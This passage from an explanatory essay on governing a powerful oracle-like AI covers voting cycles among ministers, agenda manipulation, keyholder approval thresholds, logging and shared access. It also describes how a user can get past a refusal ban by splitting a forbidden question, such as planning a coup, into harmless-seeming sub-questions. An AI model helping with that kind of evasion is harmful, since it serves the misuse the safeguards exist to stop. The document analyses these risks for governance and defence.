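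The model depends on a replacement existing, and on people heeding the warning and finishing that replacement before a rival makes the discovery independently. A new pathogen designed by an oracle might have no such remedy, and finding the design first would then be much harder to justify.

### Three ministers and three plans

Even with a safe list and well-meaning people, "humans choose" is incomplete if the people disagree. Suppose the ministers of health, finance and regional affairs must choose together, and have narrowed the malaria list to three plans. The package is nationwide vaccination, drug treatment and nets. The housing plan combines seasonal treatment with screened houses, and the spraying plan combines indoor spraying with new nets. All three ministers believe the oracle's forecasts, but they want different things:

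| Minister | Ranking, best to worst | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Package, housing, spraying | Wants the best chance of ending transmission |
| Finance | Housing, spraying, package | Wants a good chance of success but thinks the package costs too much |
| Regional affairs | Spraying, package, housing | Wants to reach every district quickly, and builders would take years |

The health and regional affairs ministers prefer the package to housing, so it wins by two votes to one. Health and finance prefer housing to spraying, but finance and regional affairs prefer spraying to the package. Whichever plan the ministers adopt, two of the three would prefer the same alternative. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

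If the ministers vote on two plans and then put the winner against the third, the order determines the result:

| First vote | Plan held back | Result if everyone votes sincerely | Result if everyone votes tactically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package or housing | Spraying | Spraying | Housing |
| Housing or spraying | Package | Package | Spraying |
| Spraying or package | Housing | Housing | Package |

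If everyone votes sincerely, the plan held back always wins. Tactical voting changes the winner, but the order still affects the result. In the first row, for example, the health minister can see that the package would lose to spraying, the plan she likes least, so she votes for housing, which wins.

The ministers might work down the oracle's list. The package scored 55, housing 52 and spraying 39, so they would vote on the package and housing first. If they voted sincerely, they would end up adopting spraying, the plan with the lowest score of the three.

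The chair of the meeting could choose the order deliberately. Earlier sections described how an agenda setter can exploit a single chooser, but here the setter doesn't need to control which plans are available. An oracle makes this easier. If the finance minister chairs the meeting and can consult the oracle privately, he can ask which order would lead his colleagues to adopt the housing plan. An honest oracle would tell him, taking tactical voting into account.

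If three people rank three plans at random, the chance of a circle like this is 12 in 216, or about 6%. With four plans, the chance that no plan beats all the others is 11%, and it keeps rising as the list grows. But real preferences aren't random. If the ministers cared only about cost, and each preferred plans closer to their own ideal budget, there would be no circle. Circles become possible when plans differ in several ways, so the rule that keeps the option list varied may also make them more likely.

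Counting points doesn't help in this case, because with two points for a first choice and one for a second, every plan gets three. The difficulty is general. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, any rule for combining people's rankings into a group ranking must sometimes break at least one of a few modest conditions, unless it always follows the same person. The ministers could still draw the order of votes by lot after everyone has seen the list, which would stop the chair from arranging the result but leave it partly to luck.

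### Rules of access

One way to prevent misuse is to require several people to approve each question before the oracle answers it. Suppose there are five keyholders, and each would approve 10% of harmful questions and 90% of useful ones, independently of the others:

| Approvals needed | Harmful questions that get through | Useful questions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | Over 99.9% |
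| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring three of the five keyholders to approve a question looks like a good compromise, although every question then has to wait for three people. Requiring all five stops almost every harmful question, but any keyholder can then block useful ones or demand something in return for approval. The figures also hold only if the keyholders decide independently. If the president appoints all five, they may approve whatever the president wants. Courts, opposition parties and perhaps neighbouring governments would have to appoint some of them, and they might disagree about what counts as harmful.

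A public log of every question and option list would make it much harder to plan a coup or rig a vote in secret. It would also reveal dangerous answers, including the ministry's list of vulnerable warehouses, and show suppliers how much the ministry was willing to pay for nets. The ministry could instead give the log to independent inspectors immediately and publish everything except the dangerous answers five years later. But a coup could happen within those five years, and the public would have to trust the inspectors to notice the planning.

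Giving rivals access addresses the problem of exclusive power more directly. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent parties. If the opposition can also consult the oracle, it can ask what the president might be planning and how to stop it. The parties would also need similar amounts of computing time, since whoever can search longer may find better plans.

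Wider access also lets more people ask for something harmful. If each user independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1% with ten users and 63% with 1,000. Sharing the oracle among ten institutions might be reasonable, while opening it to the public could be disastrous if a single answer could kill millions. Developers can also vary access by subject. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first. This gives defenders a head start but leaves OpenAI to decide whom to trust.

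Finally, the oracle could refuse some questions from everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But they also test what their models can do in cryptography, to find weaknesses before attackers do. A complete ban would stop this testing, and an exception for testers would leave some people with access to the dangerous answers.

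Users can also get around a ban by splitting a forbidden question into harmless ones. The president might ask which officers are unhappy with their pay, then which units are closest to parliament, without mentioning a coup. A system that looked for such patterns would catch more plots, but it would have to keep records on its users and would sometimes refuse officials with innocent reasons for asking.

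Any refusal rule also requires someone to decide in advance what people may ask. A ban on bioweapon designs would have wide support, but political questions are much harder to sort. The government in power would probably write any ban on asking how to remove a government. Such a ban would obstruct a coup, but might also stop an opposition party from asking how to win the next election.
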